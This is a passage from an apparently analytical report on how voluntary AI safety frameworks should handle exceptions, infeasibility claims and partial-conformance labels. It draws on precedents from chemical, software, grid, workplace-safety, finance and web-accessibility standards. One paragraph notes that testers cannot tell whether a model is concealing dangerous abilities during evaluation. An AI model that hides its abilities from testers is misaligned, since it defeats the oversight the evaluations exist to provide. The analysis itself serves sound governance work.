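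Responsible Care later provided a more direct test. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry told critics that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. Auditors can only check a company against the code as written, and these results count against the idea that drafters can fix a weak scheme by adding them, though they don't prove that certification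 was useless.

The record of ISO 14001 is also mixed. Ferron Vilchez (2016) studied 1,961 factories in several countries and found that those with more symbolic environmental behaviour were more likely to adopt the standard. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and concluded that the rigour of a programme's internal rules determines whether its members' environmental performance improves. This fits the other evidence fairly well. Audits probably help when the requirements are demanding and failure has consequences.

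Some of these findings carry over poorly to AI. King and Lenox argue that poor performers could use Responsible Care as a smokescreen because outsiders could not easily tell chemical companies apart. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they are well known and written about individually, so they can hide less easily behind membership of a scheme. Small groups may also find it easier to regulate themselves. King and Lenox mention American nuclear operators, whose industry body had a good reputation for reducing the risk of accidents. But those operators faced little competition, and their industry body could turn to a regulator. It twice did so by sharing its own assessments, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers compete fiercely, and the White House Accord has no such regulator to turn to.

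Failure would also be much harder to detect in AI. The chemical studies relied on a public emissions register and a sample of thousands of plants. AI has no comparable register of dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, and its dozen or so developers are too few for any statistical method to isolate the effect of a framework. Potoski and Prakash also don't claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the laws behind it were weaker, and many AI safety requirements have hardly any law behind them yet.

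Drafters should therefore give no credit for membership that nobody has checked, and should be wary of exceptions that only the developer reviews. They should decide in advance which requirements a developer may miss and who will review its explanation. Responsible Care's failure to reduce pollution does not justify banning exceptions, because the failure did not depend on them.

### Sorting requirements into tiers

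Programmers of safety-critical systems have a well-developed method for deciding which requirements may have exceptions. MISRA, a collaboration of manufacturers, component suppliers and engineering consultancies, publishes rules for writing safety-critical software in the programming language C. A separate document, *MISRA Compliance:2020* (MISRA, 2020), sets out how a project may depart from the rules and still claim compliance. In a forum post, MISRA (2020) announced that all its future guidelines would make this document mandatory.

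Each rule belongs to one of three tiers. The numbers below are for the 2025 edition of the C rules and come from SciTools' *MISRA C 2025*, the documentation for a code-checking tool.

| Tier | Number of rules | May a project depart from the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 22 | Never |
| Required | 154 | Only with a recorded, justified and approved deviation |
| Advisory | 47 | Yes, without a formal deviation |

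MISRA calls an exception a deviation. In the forum thread *How to handle Guidelines that are mentioned as 'Required' in 2012*, a programmer asked which rules allow deviations. MISRA's account, misra-c, replied that a project may deviate from a required rule with suitable justification and approval. Mandatory rules do not allow deviations.

MISRA's "required" rules are binding, but a project with a good reason can openly depart from one and still claim compliance. About 70 per cent of MISRA's rules are in this tier, and only one in ten is mandatory. ISO/IEC have no equivalent tier between "shall" and "should".

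A drafter could sort the requirements of an AI framework in much the same way:

1. Write down what each requirement is for. *A Rationale-Based Classification* (2021) proposes labelling every MISRA C rule with the reason for it, partly to help engineers choose between compliance and deviation. A developer that knows a test is meant to catch sabotage can look for another way to catch sabotage.
2. Ask whether a careful developer could ever have a good reason to miss the requirement. If the drafter can't think of one, and missing it could cause serious harm or hide other failures, the requirement should be mandatory.
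3. Put a requirement in the middle tier if good reasons exist but outsiders need to know when developers use them.
4. Make the rest advisory. A developer can then ignore them, so the drafter should not count them when describing how strict the framework is.
5. Fix the tiers before anyone applies the framework to a particular model.

In the example, the incident log belongs in the mandatory tier because any developer can keep one, and without it an auditor cannot tell what else went wrong. The exception register also belongs there, since a developer that could excuse itself from listing its exceptions could hide all of them. Access for outside testers fits the middle tier because it depends partly on people the developer does not control.

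The fifth step matters most when a company writes its own rules. According to the documentation for PVS-Studio, another code-checking tool, a project may raise a required MISRA rule to mandatory but may not lower it to advisory. An AI company could adopt the same restriction for any model already in development and let a lower tier apply only to later models. Anthropic could then still have narrowed its rule on insiders in May 2025, days before the rule first applied, but only for later models.

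Software can automatically detect most violations of MISRA's rules, and SciTools says that its tool supports 207 of the 223. If a programmer breaks a required rule and records no deviation, a scan will probably reveal it. AI frameworks lack this advantage. If a company gives its testers 8 days instead of 20, a scan can't detect it, so somebody has to ask the testers.

### How AI standards handle departures

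Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes a technical standard for government bodies that use AI. The standard lists 148 criteria, of which 90 are required and 58 are recommended. Some of this sorting is sensible. For instance, an agency must monitor the safety of its system, but monitoring tools are only recommended, so the agency can choose how to monitor.

Other choices are harder to understand. Monitoring costs is required, but red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is only recommended, as is a mechanism for returning to the last stable version after a failure. The drafters may have thought that small agencies with simple systems did not need red teaming. If so, a middle tier would have suited them better, because it would have let an agency skip the test by explaining that its system was simple, while still requiring the test for risky systems.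 The criteria also include no instructions for an agency that cannot meet a required one.

ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to write a statement of applicability. In it, the organisation lists the controls, or specific safeguards, that it considers necessary and justifies leaving out any of the standard's reference controls. Some controls are left out because they don't apply. For example, a company that buys no data doesn't need a control for data suppliers. But an organisation can also exclude a control because it judged the control unnecessary in its own risk assessment, which is closer to an exception. If the organisation has underestimated a risk, it will probably exclude the control that would have reduced it.

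Requiring an organisation to justify leaving out a control is better than a bare "where appropriate", because an auditor can challenge the justification. But customers who see only the certificate will not know which controls the organisation left out.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice attaches conditions to some of its requirements. A developer can also sign only part of the Code, which affects how it may describe itself but does not excuse it from the part it signed.

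One exception lightens a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This is reasonable, since a company that makes a small change to a well-tested model would learn little from repeating every test. But the reference model should have gone through a full assessment. Otherwise a developer could compare each model with the one before it, find only a small difference every time, and end up with a model very different from any it had properly tested. The comparison has to cover safeguards as well as capabilities, because a model that is no more capable than the reference model can still be more dangerous if its safeguards are weaker.

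The other condition exempts a developer from independent external evaluation if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. This is much better than "where feasible" because it names one obstacle, which the developer can prove with records of its search. The obstacle is also real if the Frontier Model Forum is right that evaluators are scarce, although its members benefit if people believe that.

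The weakness is that the developer sets the terms. It can pay too little, allow too little time or demand that evaluators keep their findings secret, and then report that nobody suitable accepted. To judge whether the search was fair, an outsider needs to see the offer as well as the replies. A failed search also doesn't make the model safer, so a developer that goes ahead without an evaluator should assume that its own tests missed something and leave a wider margin for error.

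### What a usable clause must state

The five questions for telling a bounded exception from a way out were for readers of existing clauses. Drafters need to be more specific, and they also need to ask for evidence. A usable clause states six things:

- The grounds, meaning the circumstances in which a developer may ask for the exception. It helps to name some that do not count, such as a competitor's launch.
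- The evidence that the developer must produce, and when. How to weigh that evidence is a separate problem, but nobody can weigh records that the developer did not keep.
- The substitute measure, which has to serve the same purpose as the requirement. A drafter who has written down the purpose will find this easier.
- The approver, who should not be responsible for the product that benefits.
- The end date, or an event that will certainly happen. "Until circumstances allow" is no use.
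- What the developer must disclose, to whom and by when.

Anthropic has a policy on how people can report noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its paragraph on exceptions names a form for requesting one and requires approval, but gives no grounds for granting one. The form is useful because it leaves a record. But the approver has no criteria for judging a request, and could grant a bad one or refuse a good one without breaking the policy.

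A reporting policy is a poor place for open-ended discretion because its purpose is to reveal other breaches. Most of the policy should probably be mandatory, with exceptions only for details such as how quickly the company must respond. Anthropic may have wanted this discretion for cases it couldn't predict, and it may never have granted an exception.

The tester-access requirement from the example illustrates the six parts. With a bare qualifier, it would read: "The developer shall give outside testers 20 working days of access to each new model before release, where feasible."

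"Feasible" is a problem here because a developer can nearly always allow 20 days of testing by releasing the model later. If a security fault interrupts the testing, the developer can fix the fault and resume. When a company says it had time for only 8 days, it usually means it did not want to delay the launch. A good clause should therefore excuse the developer only if waiting would be dangerous, or if the developer has already waited and still has no testers.

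A redraft could keep the first part of the sentence, delete "where feasible", and add the following:

1. Grounds: The developer may give fewer than 20 days, but no fewer than 5, in two cases. In the first, the new model repairs a serious safety fault in a model already in public use, and waiting would leave people exposed. In the second, the testers have withdrawn for reasons outside the developer's control, and the developer has already postponed the release by 20 working days to find others. Launch dates, costs and competitors' releases are not grounds.
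2. Evidence: Before release, the developer shall file a written description of the fault, or its invitations to testers with the terms it offered and their replies.
3. Substitute measure: The developer shall give the same or other testers the remaining days after release. Until they finish, it shall offer the model only to existing customers and shall not publish the weights.
4. Approver: A committee of directors who do not manage the release shall decide, after hearing from the testers.
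5. End: The exception ends when testers have had 20 days in total, and at the latest 30 working days after release. It covers one model.
6. Disclosure: On the day of release, the developer shall publish the ground, the number of days it gave, the substitute measure and the end date.

The numbers are debatable, and a drafter might want a minimum of 10 days or a shorter postponement for small companies. The ban on publishing weights should stay, because once anyone can keep a copy of the model, testing it later is no substitute for testing it before release. The weakest part is having directors approve exceptions, since they also gain from a successful launch. If the scheme has a standards body with competent staff, that body should decide instead.

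Under the redraft, the developer in the example would have to say why its testers got only 8 days. If it was rushing out a repair, it would qualify for the exception but would have to give the testers another 12 days. If it wanted to keep its launch date, it would not qualify, and the auditor would record an unmet requirement.

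## How to judge a claim that a requirement is infeasible

Even with a well-drafted exception clause, someone must decide whether the developer's evidence is good enough. If the framework contains only the words "where feasible", that person must first work out what the developer is claiming.

### Five claims behind one word

The evidence needed to judge a claim that a requirement is infeasible depends on what the developer means. It may mean that nobody knows how to meet the requirement, that the developer itself lacks the means, that meeting it would cost too much or cause too much delay, that a law or contract forbids it, or that meeting it would make people less safe.

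The claim that no method exists is most plausible for properties that current tests cannot measure. For example, a framework might require a developer to show that its model does not conceal dangerous abilities during testing. Testers can look for signs of concealment, but if they find none, they cannot tell whether the ability is absent or well hidden. The claim is false if any other developer has met the requirement. Otherwise, the developer can support it with records of the methods it tried, the reasons each one failed, and the opinion of independent specialists.

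Even a true claim of infeasibility rarely excuses a developer from the whole requirement. The developer can still run the best tests available and state what they might miss. If nobody can measure whether a model conceals its abilities, the developer also can't reassure the public that it doesn't.

A developer may instead lack the staff, equipment or expertise that others have. It can show this with quotes from suppliers, unsuccessful job advertisements and the date it started looking. A small company may well have a good case, but a company that can afford to train one of the most advanced models will struggle to show that it cannot afford a dozen testers.

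A claim that there isn't enough time to run a test should usually be treated as a claim about cost, because the developer could delay the release. The developer should estimate both the cost of the delay and the risk to people if it skips the test, because nobody can judge whether the cost is too high without knowing the risk.

A developer that says the law forbids something should be able to cite the provision. It should also show that it looked for a lawful way to meet most of the requirement. For example, privacy law might prevent a company from giving outside testers its users' conversations, but the company could perhaps remove the personal details or write artificial conversations instead. Contracts deserve less weight than laws because the developer agreed to them. A confidentiality agreement signed after the developer adopted the framework should count for almost nothing.

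Finally, a developer may argue that meeting the requirement would raise risk, as in Exception B, where the developer withheld its biological test results. This claim is hard to check because the developer can say that the supporting details are too dangerous to share. Someone with the right expertise therefore has to read them in confidence. The developer should also explain why a safer form of compliance would not work. For example, publishing the number of tests that a model passed is probably safe, even though publishing a recipe for a weapon is not.

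### Two legal tests and the burden of proof

US workplace safety law has a defence for employers who could not follow a safety standard. In *Harry C. Crooker & Sons, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission*, a federal appeals court explained that the employer must prove that complying was impossible or would have made the work itself impossible. The employer must also prove that it took alternative steps to protect its workers, or that none were available.

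The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that lawyers used to call this defence by a stricter name, the "impossibility defense". Employers can now rely on economic as well as technological obstacles. They also have a separate "greater hazard" defence when following the standard would have put workers in more danger. The developer's argument for Exception B resembles this second defence.

The duty to use alternative protection is the most useful part of this law for AI frameworks. An employer that proves it could not install guard rails still loses if it lets people work at the edge of a roof with no protection, unless it can show that nothing else was available. By the same logic, a developer that cannot arrange an outside test should not get an exception if it has done nothing instead.

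Who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a claim of infeasibility succeeds. OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to safety citations, used to require the government to show that some alternative protection was feasible. A federal appeals court disagreed and put the burden on the employer. One opinion in OSHRC's *Dun-Par Engineered Form Co* then rejected the company's infeasibility defence because the company had not met this burden. The writer expressly left open whether safety nets and catch platforms are feasible in building construction generally. The same evidence might have cleared the company if the burden had been on the government.

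AI developers should have to prove that a requirement is infeasible, because they have the schedules, budgets and test records. If an auditor had to prove that a test was feasible, a developer could avoid the test by keeping poor records.

British law deals more directly with cost. Many British safety duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case on those words is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949 after a collapse in an underground roadway killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith held that, before any accident happens, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if it shows that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that the risk is insignificant by comparison.

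Suppose a delay would cost a developer $10 million and prevent harm fairly estimated at $6 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the developer refuse to wait, but the *Edwards* test probably would not, because a cost of less than twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If the delay would prevent only $10,000 of harm, the developer would have a strong defence. The court did not set a ratio, so cases in between require judgement.

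This calculation is much harder for AI because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a particular model will help someone cause a catastrophe. The developer also loses money from a delay while other people bear most of the risk, so its estimates are likely to favour release. A framework that adopts this test should have people with no stake in the launch estimate the risk.

The American test works better for claims that no method exists, that the developer lacks the means or that the law forbids compliance. The British test works better for claims about cost and delay because it specifies how large the burden has to be. Under either test, an employer whose claim is challenged has to persuade a court or tribunal. Most voluntary AI frameworks have no equivalent body, so who applies the test matters more than how it is worded.

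### "Where technically feasible" on the electricity grid

American cybersecurity rules for the electricity grid have contained a feasibility clause for almost two decades. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and both can enforce them. The rules are mandatory, and a power company cannot rewrite one that it expects to break.

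NERC submitted the first eight standards in 2006. Some of the requirements applied only where "technically feasible", because strict rules would have forced companies to retire long-lived equipment early. FERC approved the standards in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), usually known as Order 706, but would not let companies grant themselves exceptions. It wanted "technically feasible" read narrowly, without regard to business judgement, although it allowed for operational and safety considerations. It also wanted each case decided separately.

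FERC approved a procedure for judging such claims in January 2010. A company had to apply to one of NERC's regional bodies, justify the exception, and offer substitute measures that gave at least comparable security. It also needed approval from its own senior management and a plan for eventually doing without the exception. *Cyber Security* (Binder, 2010), a set of slides by a FERC official, lists enabling "more demanding requirements" as a benefit of exceptions. Drafters of voluntary frameworks have the same reason to allow them.

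The procedure created a lot of work. NERC (2013) reported that it and the regional bodies had processed over 3,800 requests in about three years. That September, FERC (2013) approved changes that let a company use one request for several similar devices.

A later version of the standards greatly reduced the number of exceptions. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) counted 329 in force on 30 June 2024, covering 11,051 pieces of equipment or systems. These exceptions were held by 94 companies, about a third of the 270 with systems important enough that they might need one.

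| Ground for the exception | Number in force |
|---|---|
| Not technically possible | 294 |
| Operationally infeasible | 29 |
| Cost exceeds the benefit to reliability | 3 |
| Unacceptable safety risk | 2 |
| Conflict with another law or regulation | 1 |

Cost probably matters in these exceptions, even though it barely appears in the figures. When a company reports that something is "not technically possible", it generally means that a particular device cannot do it, and the company could often buy one that can. Order 706 attributed the exceptions to the cost of replacing old equipment before the end of its useful life, and most of the 44 exceptions that ended in the year to June 2024 did so because companies had installed equipment that could comply. An AI developer that calls a test impossible on its present systems should also have to say what it would cost to change them.

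The regional bodies approved 78 new or amended exceptions that year and turned down seven. Three of the seven had inaccurate equipment counts, one went to the wrong region, and a regional body rejected another by accident. In the other two cases, the company decided it did not need an exception. None of the seven seems to have failed because a reviewer disbelieved the company. This may be because companies submit only strong claims when they know someone will read them, or because reviewers rarely push back.

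NERC argued that the exception procedure was becoming less valuable relative to its burden as companies retired old equipment. Companies agreed that it was burdensome, complaining, for example, that they needed fresh approval to add a device to an existing exception even when the substitute measures were the same. In July 2024 NERC therefore asked FERC to replace "where technically feasible" with "per system capability" in nine requirements and to add the new phrase to six others that had previously had no exception. Under the new wording, a company would decide for itself whether a system was incapable of meeting a requirement. If it was, the company would choose an equally effective alternative and keep a record in case an auditor asked.

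FERC objected in a September 2025 proposed rule, *Virtualization Reliability Standards*. It pointed out that neither it nor NERC would know how many exceptions companies were taking, except for those found in an audit or similar check. NERC had not defined when a company could use the phrase. FERC recalled that in 2008 it had also ordered NERC to remove wording that let companies simply accept a risk, calling it "an uncontrolled exception from compliance". It asked why anyone still needed exceptions for old equipment after 15 years, and said it was inclined either to abolish them or to restore the old wording.

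The replies persuaded it not to abolish exceptions. An association of grid companies said that satellite clocks and door control panels still could not meet some of the requirements. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power supplier, warned that replacing old equipment at once could cause compatibility problems with other systems. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, said that some new technologies could not comply either.

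The final rule, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), came out on 19 March 2026 as Order 919. FERC accepted "per system capability" and gave up prior approval, but it directed NERC to provide three things in return:

- clear criteria for using the exception, including what companies must document and their duty to take alternative measures;
- compulsory reports from companies that use it, giving the requirement concerned, the reason and the alternative measures;
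- an annual report to FERC with anonymised totals.

NERC had assured FERC that the new phrase "does not act like an exception". But FERC noticed that the duty to take alternative measures appeared only in NERC's petition and comments, so a company could not have learned of it from the standards.

The order took effect on 26 May 2026 (FERC, 2026). On NERC's timetable, the new standards become mandatory in July 2028. Companies may adopt them early, from about November 2026, and NERC must have its criteria ready by then. Nobody yet knows whether reporting will control exceptions as well as approval did.

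The 2026 arrangement is a weak precedent for letting AI companies skip the approval stage. FERC gave up prior approval only after more than 15 years of experience, and it still worried that there was "no track record" for exceptions that companies grant themselves. AI developers have no comparable history of approved exceptions, and their claims are harder to check. It is easier to test whether a door panel accepts a longer password than whether a company had time for another week of safety work.

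Reviewing requests for exceptions should also take less work in AI than it did for the grid, where regional bodies had to process thousands of them. If each of the dozen or so AI developers with a published framework asked for ten exceptions a year, a small staff could read them all.

### What makes a substitute measure adequate

Under the grid procedure, a substitute has to provide at least comparable security. The payment card industry has more detailed criteria. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that handle card data, mostly through their contracts with banks and card companies. A business with a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint may use what the standard calls a compensating control. To qualify, the control must:

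1. meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement;
2. give a similar level of defence against the risk that the requirement addresses;
3. go "above and beyond" the other requirements of the standard;
4. be proportionate to the extra risk that the business creates by not meeting the requirement;
5. address the requirement now and in future, since a control cannot make up for a task that the business missed in the past.

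The third criterion rules out a common trick, which is to offer a substitute that the framework already requires. For example, a developer that skips a test before release can't offer post-release monitoring in its place if the framework already requires that monitoring. It would have to add something, such as checking a larger share of conversations or responding to alerts more quickly.

Many of the grid's substitutes might not pass this criterion. NERC reports that most compensating measures consist of complying with requirements in related standards. It nevertheless concludes that the exceptions provide security comparable to strict compliance. That may be right, because several overlapping defences can make up for a weak device, but the conclusion comes from the same bodies that approve the exceptions.

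The first two criteria depend on the purpose of the requirement. If outsiders are supposed to catch mistakes in how a developer ran its tests, letting them watch the tests or rerun a random sample on the developer's own machines would be a much better substitute than a review of the test design. Neither watching nor rerunning the tests gives outsiders full independence, so the developer should say what its substitute doesn't cover.

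The fourth criterion means that a substitute for an important safeguard has to be stronger than a substitute for a minor one. The fifth is awkward for AI because many requirements apply before release. Testing a model a month after launch is worth doing and may find a serious fault, but it cannot protect the people who used the model during that month.

### A procedure for deciding

The person deciding can combine these tests into a procedure and should take the steps in order, because a claim that fails an early step needs no further review.

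1. Quote the words that the developer says it cannot meet, and identify the model and dates concerned. If the requirement doesn't apply to the developer, it needs no exception.
2. Name the kind of infeasibility. If the developer makes several claims, judge each separately, since two weak reasons do not add up to a strong one.
3. Look for other ways to meet the requirement, such as starting earlier, releasing later, hiring help or restricting who sees the results.
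4. Find out when the developer learned of the obstacle and whether it created the obstacle itself. A developer that booked its testers the week before launch should not benefit from their full diaries.
5. Weigh the evidence. For a missing method, missing means or a legal ban, the developer must show that it could not comply. For cost or delay, it must show a gross disproportion. For a claim about risk, it must show that even the safest way of complying would be more dangerous than not complying.
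6. Cut the exception down to what the developer has proved. If it can do 15 days of testing out of 20, the exception covers five.
7. Check the substitute measure against the criteria above. Refuse the exception if the developer has no adequate substitute and cannot show that none exists.
8. Record the decision and the reasons before release, with an end date. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, refuse.

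A drafter may have ruled out some of these claims in advance, by making a requirement mandatory or by listing the permitted grounds. The developer then cannot make those claims at step 5.

In a voluntary framework, a developer that is refused an exception may still be free to release its product, but it must say that it has not met the requirement. This makes it easier for a reviewer to be strict, because the reviewer is deciding what the developer can truthfully claim and does not have to take responsibility for cancelling a product.

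The procedure is worth little if the head of the product team carries it out. If there is a standards body, it should decide, as happens with the power grid. Otherwise the developer can appoint an outside reviewer, give that person access to the evidence, and promise in advance to publish the verdict. The reviewer needs a fixed term, because someone the company can dismiss after one refusal isn't independent.

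Some developers will still judge their own infeasibility claims, because their framework has no outside body to do so and they do not want to create one. They can at least have the product team make the request, a second employee argue against it, and directors who do not manage the release decide. The company should also send the file to an outsider who cannot block the decision but can publish a disagreement. Directors who approve a weak claim then risk some embarrassment, which is a modest safeguard.

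If a released model has a dangerous fault and a repair is ready, the directors may have to decide within hours. In that case, they can give provisional approval and have the outsider review the decision afterwards.

### Exception A

In the invented example, outside testers were supposed to have 20 working days with the model before release but got 8. The developer wants an exception for the missing 12. Suppose it argues that 20 days of testing were impossible because it finished the final version only 8 working days before launch.

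The developer could have given the testers 20 days by launching 12 working days later, so its claim of infeasibility is a claim about delay. To justify it, the developer would have to show that the burden of waiting was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Wanting to keep an ordinary launch date is unlikely to be enough.

But suppose the developer can show this, perhaps because the new model repairs a dangerous fault in the old one. At step 3, the reviewer discovers that the developer could have shared an earlier version of the model 15 working days before the testers' access began. The testers could then have worked for 15 days on the earlier version and 8 on the final one, a total of 23 days.

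Early access would have closed the gap only if the two versions were similar enough. Let *f* be the share of a day's work on the earlier version that would still have been useful for the final one. Early access would then have reduced the 12 missing days to 12 − 15*f*, or to zero if the result is negative.

| Useful share of early testing (*f*) | Days still missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 8.25 |
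| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 |

If at least 80 per cent of the early work would have carried over, the developer could have avoided the whole shortfall. That is plausible if the developer made only small adjustments in the last few weeks. If it retrained the model heavily or replaced its safeguards, less of the early work would have carried over. The developer has the records of these changes, so it should have to produce them. If it doesn't, the reviewer should assume that the early work would have been useful.

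The share will probably differ between tests. Testers checking a model for knowledge of dangerous biology could have learned a lot from the earlier version and prepared their equipment and questions. Those trying to break the final safeguards would have had less to work on if the safeguards did not exist yet. The developer might therefore have a fair claim for a few days of safeguard testing, but not for 12 days of every kind of testing.

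The claim fails even though the developer could object that the standard requires 20 days with the version it releases, so work on an earlier version would not have counted. Early access was still an obvious substitute measure, and the developer did not offer it. Under the American test, an employer that ignores an available alternative loses its defence even if it proves that compliance was impossible. Under the British test, the developer would have to argue that sharing a version it already had was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

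A security problem would be a better reason, for example if the earlier version had no safeguards and the developer feared that someone would steal or misuse it. The reviewer should then ask why the testers could not have used it under supervision on the developer's premises. A convincing answer would justify withholding the earlier version, but the developer would still need another substitute.

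The testers' availability could also justify an exception for only some of the missing days. Suppose their diaries show that they were free for only 5 of the 15 earlier days. Even if all of that work had carried over, they would have had 13 useful days, still 7 too few. The developer could ask for an exception for those 7 days if it had invited the testers in good time and offered an adequate substitute for the missing days. No exception should cover the other 5 days, because they were available and the developer did not use them.

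## How to label partial conformance

Once a reviewer has ruled on each exception, the developer has to describe the result to customers and the public, most of whom will read only a sentence or two. The developer in the invented example met 34 requirements, missed one and had exceptions for two. It could truthfully say either that it met most of the standard or that it failed to meet it. Customers would react very differently to these statements, so a framework should specify which wording it allows.

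### All or nothing

Investment firms are tempted to present their past results generously, since good results attract clients. *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, is a voluntary standard for calculating and presenting those results. Under the standard, a firm that misses any applicable requirement may not claim partial compliance, for example by saying it meets the standards "except for" one rule.

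The claim covers the whole firm, so complying for one fund is not enough. Before first making the claim, the firm must have complied for five years, or since it was founded if that is more recent. A similar rule in AI would stop a developer from claiming conformance for its best-tested model while its other models fell short.

In its handbook to the standards, CFA Institute (2020) explains that a firm claiming compliance is telling clients that it has met every applicable requirement. It adds that a firm may not describe its calculation method as "consistent" with the standards, because compliance involves much more than a method. Software companies may say that their programs satisfy the calculation requirements, but they may not imply that using the programs makes a customer compliant. AI safety frameworks will need a similar rule if companies start selling testing tools under the name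 of a safety standard.

The standards themselves contain two exceptions. A firm that buys another has a year to bring the new assets into compliance. If the law conflicts with the standards, the firm must obey the law and disclose the conflict in its report. Outsiders can check both conditions fairly easily, and a firm cannot add a third exception just because it finds a requirement awkward.

The rule's weakness is that it treats a firm that misses one requirement the same as one that meets none. The handbook bars firms that do not comply from referring to the standards when presenting their performance. A firm that missed one requirement therefore can't tell clients that it met the rest, and clients can't distinguish it from a firm that never tried. A claim of compliance may also be wrong, since CFA Institute strongly recommends outside verification but does not require it.

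### Levels and grades

Some standards have a separate label for those who meet all the binding requirements but not all the recommendations. IETF's *RFC1122* (1989), a specification for computers connected to the internet, calls a product "unconditionally compliant" if it satisfies every "must" and every "should". A product that satisfies every "must" but misses at least one "should" is "conditionally compliant". If it misses any "must", it is not compliant. A later internet specification, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *1.2 Requirements*, uses the same labels.

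These labels give manufacturers a reason to follow recommendations they could otherwise ignore. But "conditionally" is a poor word because it suggests the manufacturer has promised to do something later. The label is also the same whether the manufacturer ignored one recommendation or all of them.

The labels don't help a developer that has an exception to a binding requirement. Under another specification, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *1.1.2 Requirements*, violating a "must" is a "fundamental error" that is never justified. The developer in the example would be "not compliant" on all three of its departures, even though someone had approved two of them.

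Grades divide the requirements into levels. For example, under the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) guidelines for making websites usable by people with disabilities, a page can conform at level A, AA or AAA. Each level adds requirements to the one below, so the owner of a site that meets only the basic requirements can truthfully claim conformance at level A and has higher levels to aim for.

The risk is that everyone stops at the middle grade. W3C's working draft *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) says that relatively few organisations attempt AAA, the top level. Specialists in cognitive disability proposed 70 new requirements for version 2.1 of the guidelines. Only four to six were added, depending on how one counts, and one of those was at level AA. The others went into AAA, where most website owners ignore them.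 If the drafters of an AI standard put the hardest safety tests in the top grade, developers could advertise a respectable middle grade without running them.

Customers may also mistake a grade for a judgment of the product's safety. A developer could earn the top grade for testing by testing a model thoroughly, finding it dangerous and reporting this accurately.

### Partial conformance with a stated cause

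W3C's conformance rules apply to whole web pages, so a single inaccessible advertisement can make a page fail. The page's owner may have little control over advertisements or visitors' comments. According to the W3C draft, the guidelines therefore give owners two options. They can monitor the page, repair any faulty content within two business days and claim conformance to the best of their knowledge, or they can publish a statement of partial conformance if the page could conform without the outside content.

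Despite its name, a statement of partial conformance is an admission that a page does not conform. *WCAG and Accessibility*, a guide for website owners by the company Bureau of Internet Accessibility, quotes W3C's definition, under which the owner states "that the page does not conform, but could conform if certain parts were removed". According to the unofficial guide wcag22aa-org.pages.dev, owners can make a similar statement for pages in languages that lack accessibility support, for example because screen readers cannot pronounce them.

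The form is useful because it ties the shortfall to one cause and implies that everything else conforms. The developer in the example couldn't use it, since nobody else stopped the developer from keeping an incident log. A company that builds a product on another developer's model might have a better case. It could say that its product does not conform because the company did not train the model and cannot inspect the records, but that the product would conform if the training requirements were set aside.

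The W3C draft criticizes both options. A statement of partial conformance warns visitors about inaccessible content but does little to make the content usable. The two-day limit is not much help on a page that changes hundreds of times in that time. The draft lists authors from Amazon, which has an interest in easier rules for large websites, but these criticisms seem fair.

The draft also suggests that website owners have more control over outside content than they might admit. They can put accessibility terms in their contracts with advertisers, or ask visitors to describe the pictures they upload. Likewise, an AI company that blames its supplier for missing records should have to show that it asked for them before signing the contract.

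Some website owners prefer to say that their sites "substantially conform". W3C has never defined this phrase or set a level of conformance that would justify it, so an owner can use it for almost any website.

The name "partial conformance" may also change. In August 2026 the editors of the next version of the guidelines sent out a survey about what to call it, and minutes published by W3C (2026) record "partial non-conformance" as an alternative. This is clumsier, but it makes the failure to conform clearer. "Partial conformance" is convenient for analysts who have already defined it, but a developer that uses it in an advertisement will probably give customers too good an impression.

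### Signing one chapter of the EU Code

A developer can also narrow its claim by adopting only part of a framework. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

By signing, xAI promised to follow that whole chapter. Someone would have to check what the company does to know whether it has kept that promise. The signature does not cover how xAI handles copyright or documents its models. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but the Act's duties on transparency and copyright apply to xAI even though it did not sign those chapters, so it has to show in some other way that it meets them.

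The two unsigned chapters are neither exceptions nor unmet requirements, because xAI never adopted those parts of the Code. It would also be wrong to conclude from the missing signatures that xAI breaks the law.

"xAI has signed the safety and security chapter of the Code" is an accurate label, but "xAI has signed the Code" is misleading because most readers would assume that it had signed all three chapters. A percentage would be more misleading still, because a company that signed one chapter and met every requirement in it would score 100 per cent, while a company that signed all three and missed one requirement would score less, even if it had done far more. Any label for partial adoption should state which part the developer adopted before it states a result.

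### Scoring the White House commitments

Many AI pledges have no rule for labelling partial conformance, so outsiders have to invent one. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Nobody created a system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments, which included having testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights, marking AI-generated sound and images, and reporting their models' limitations.

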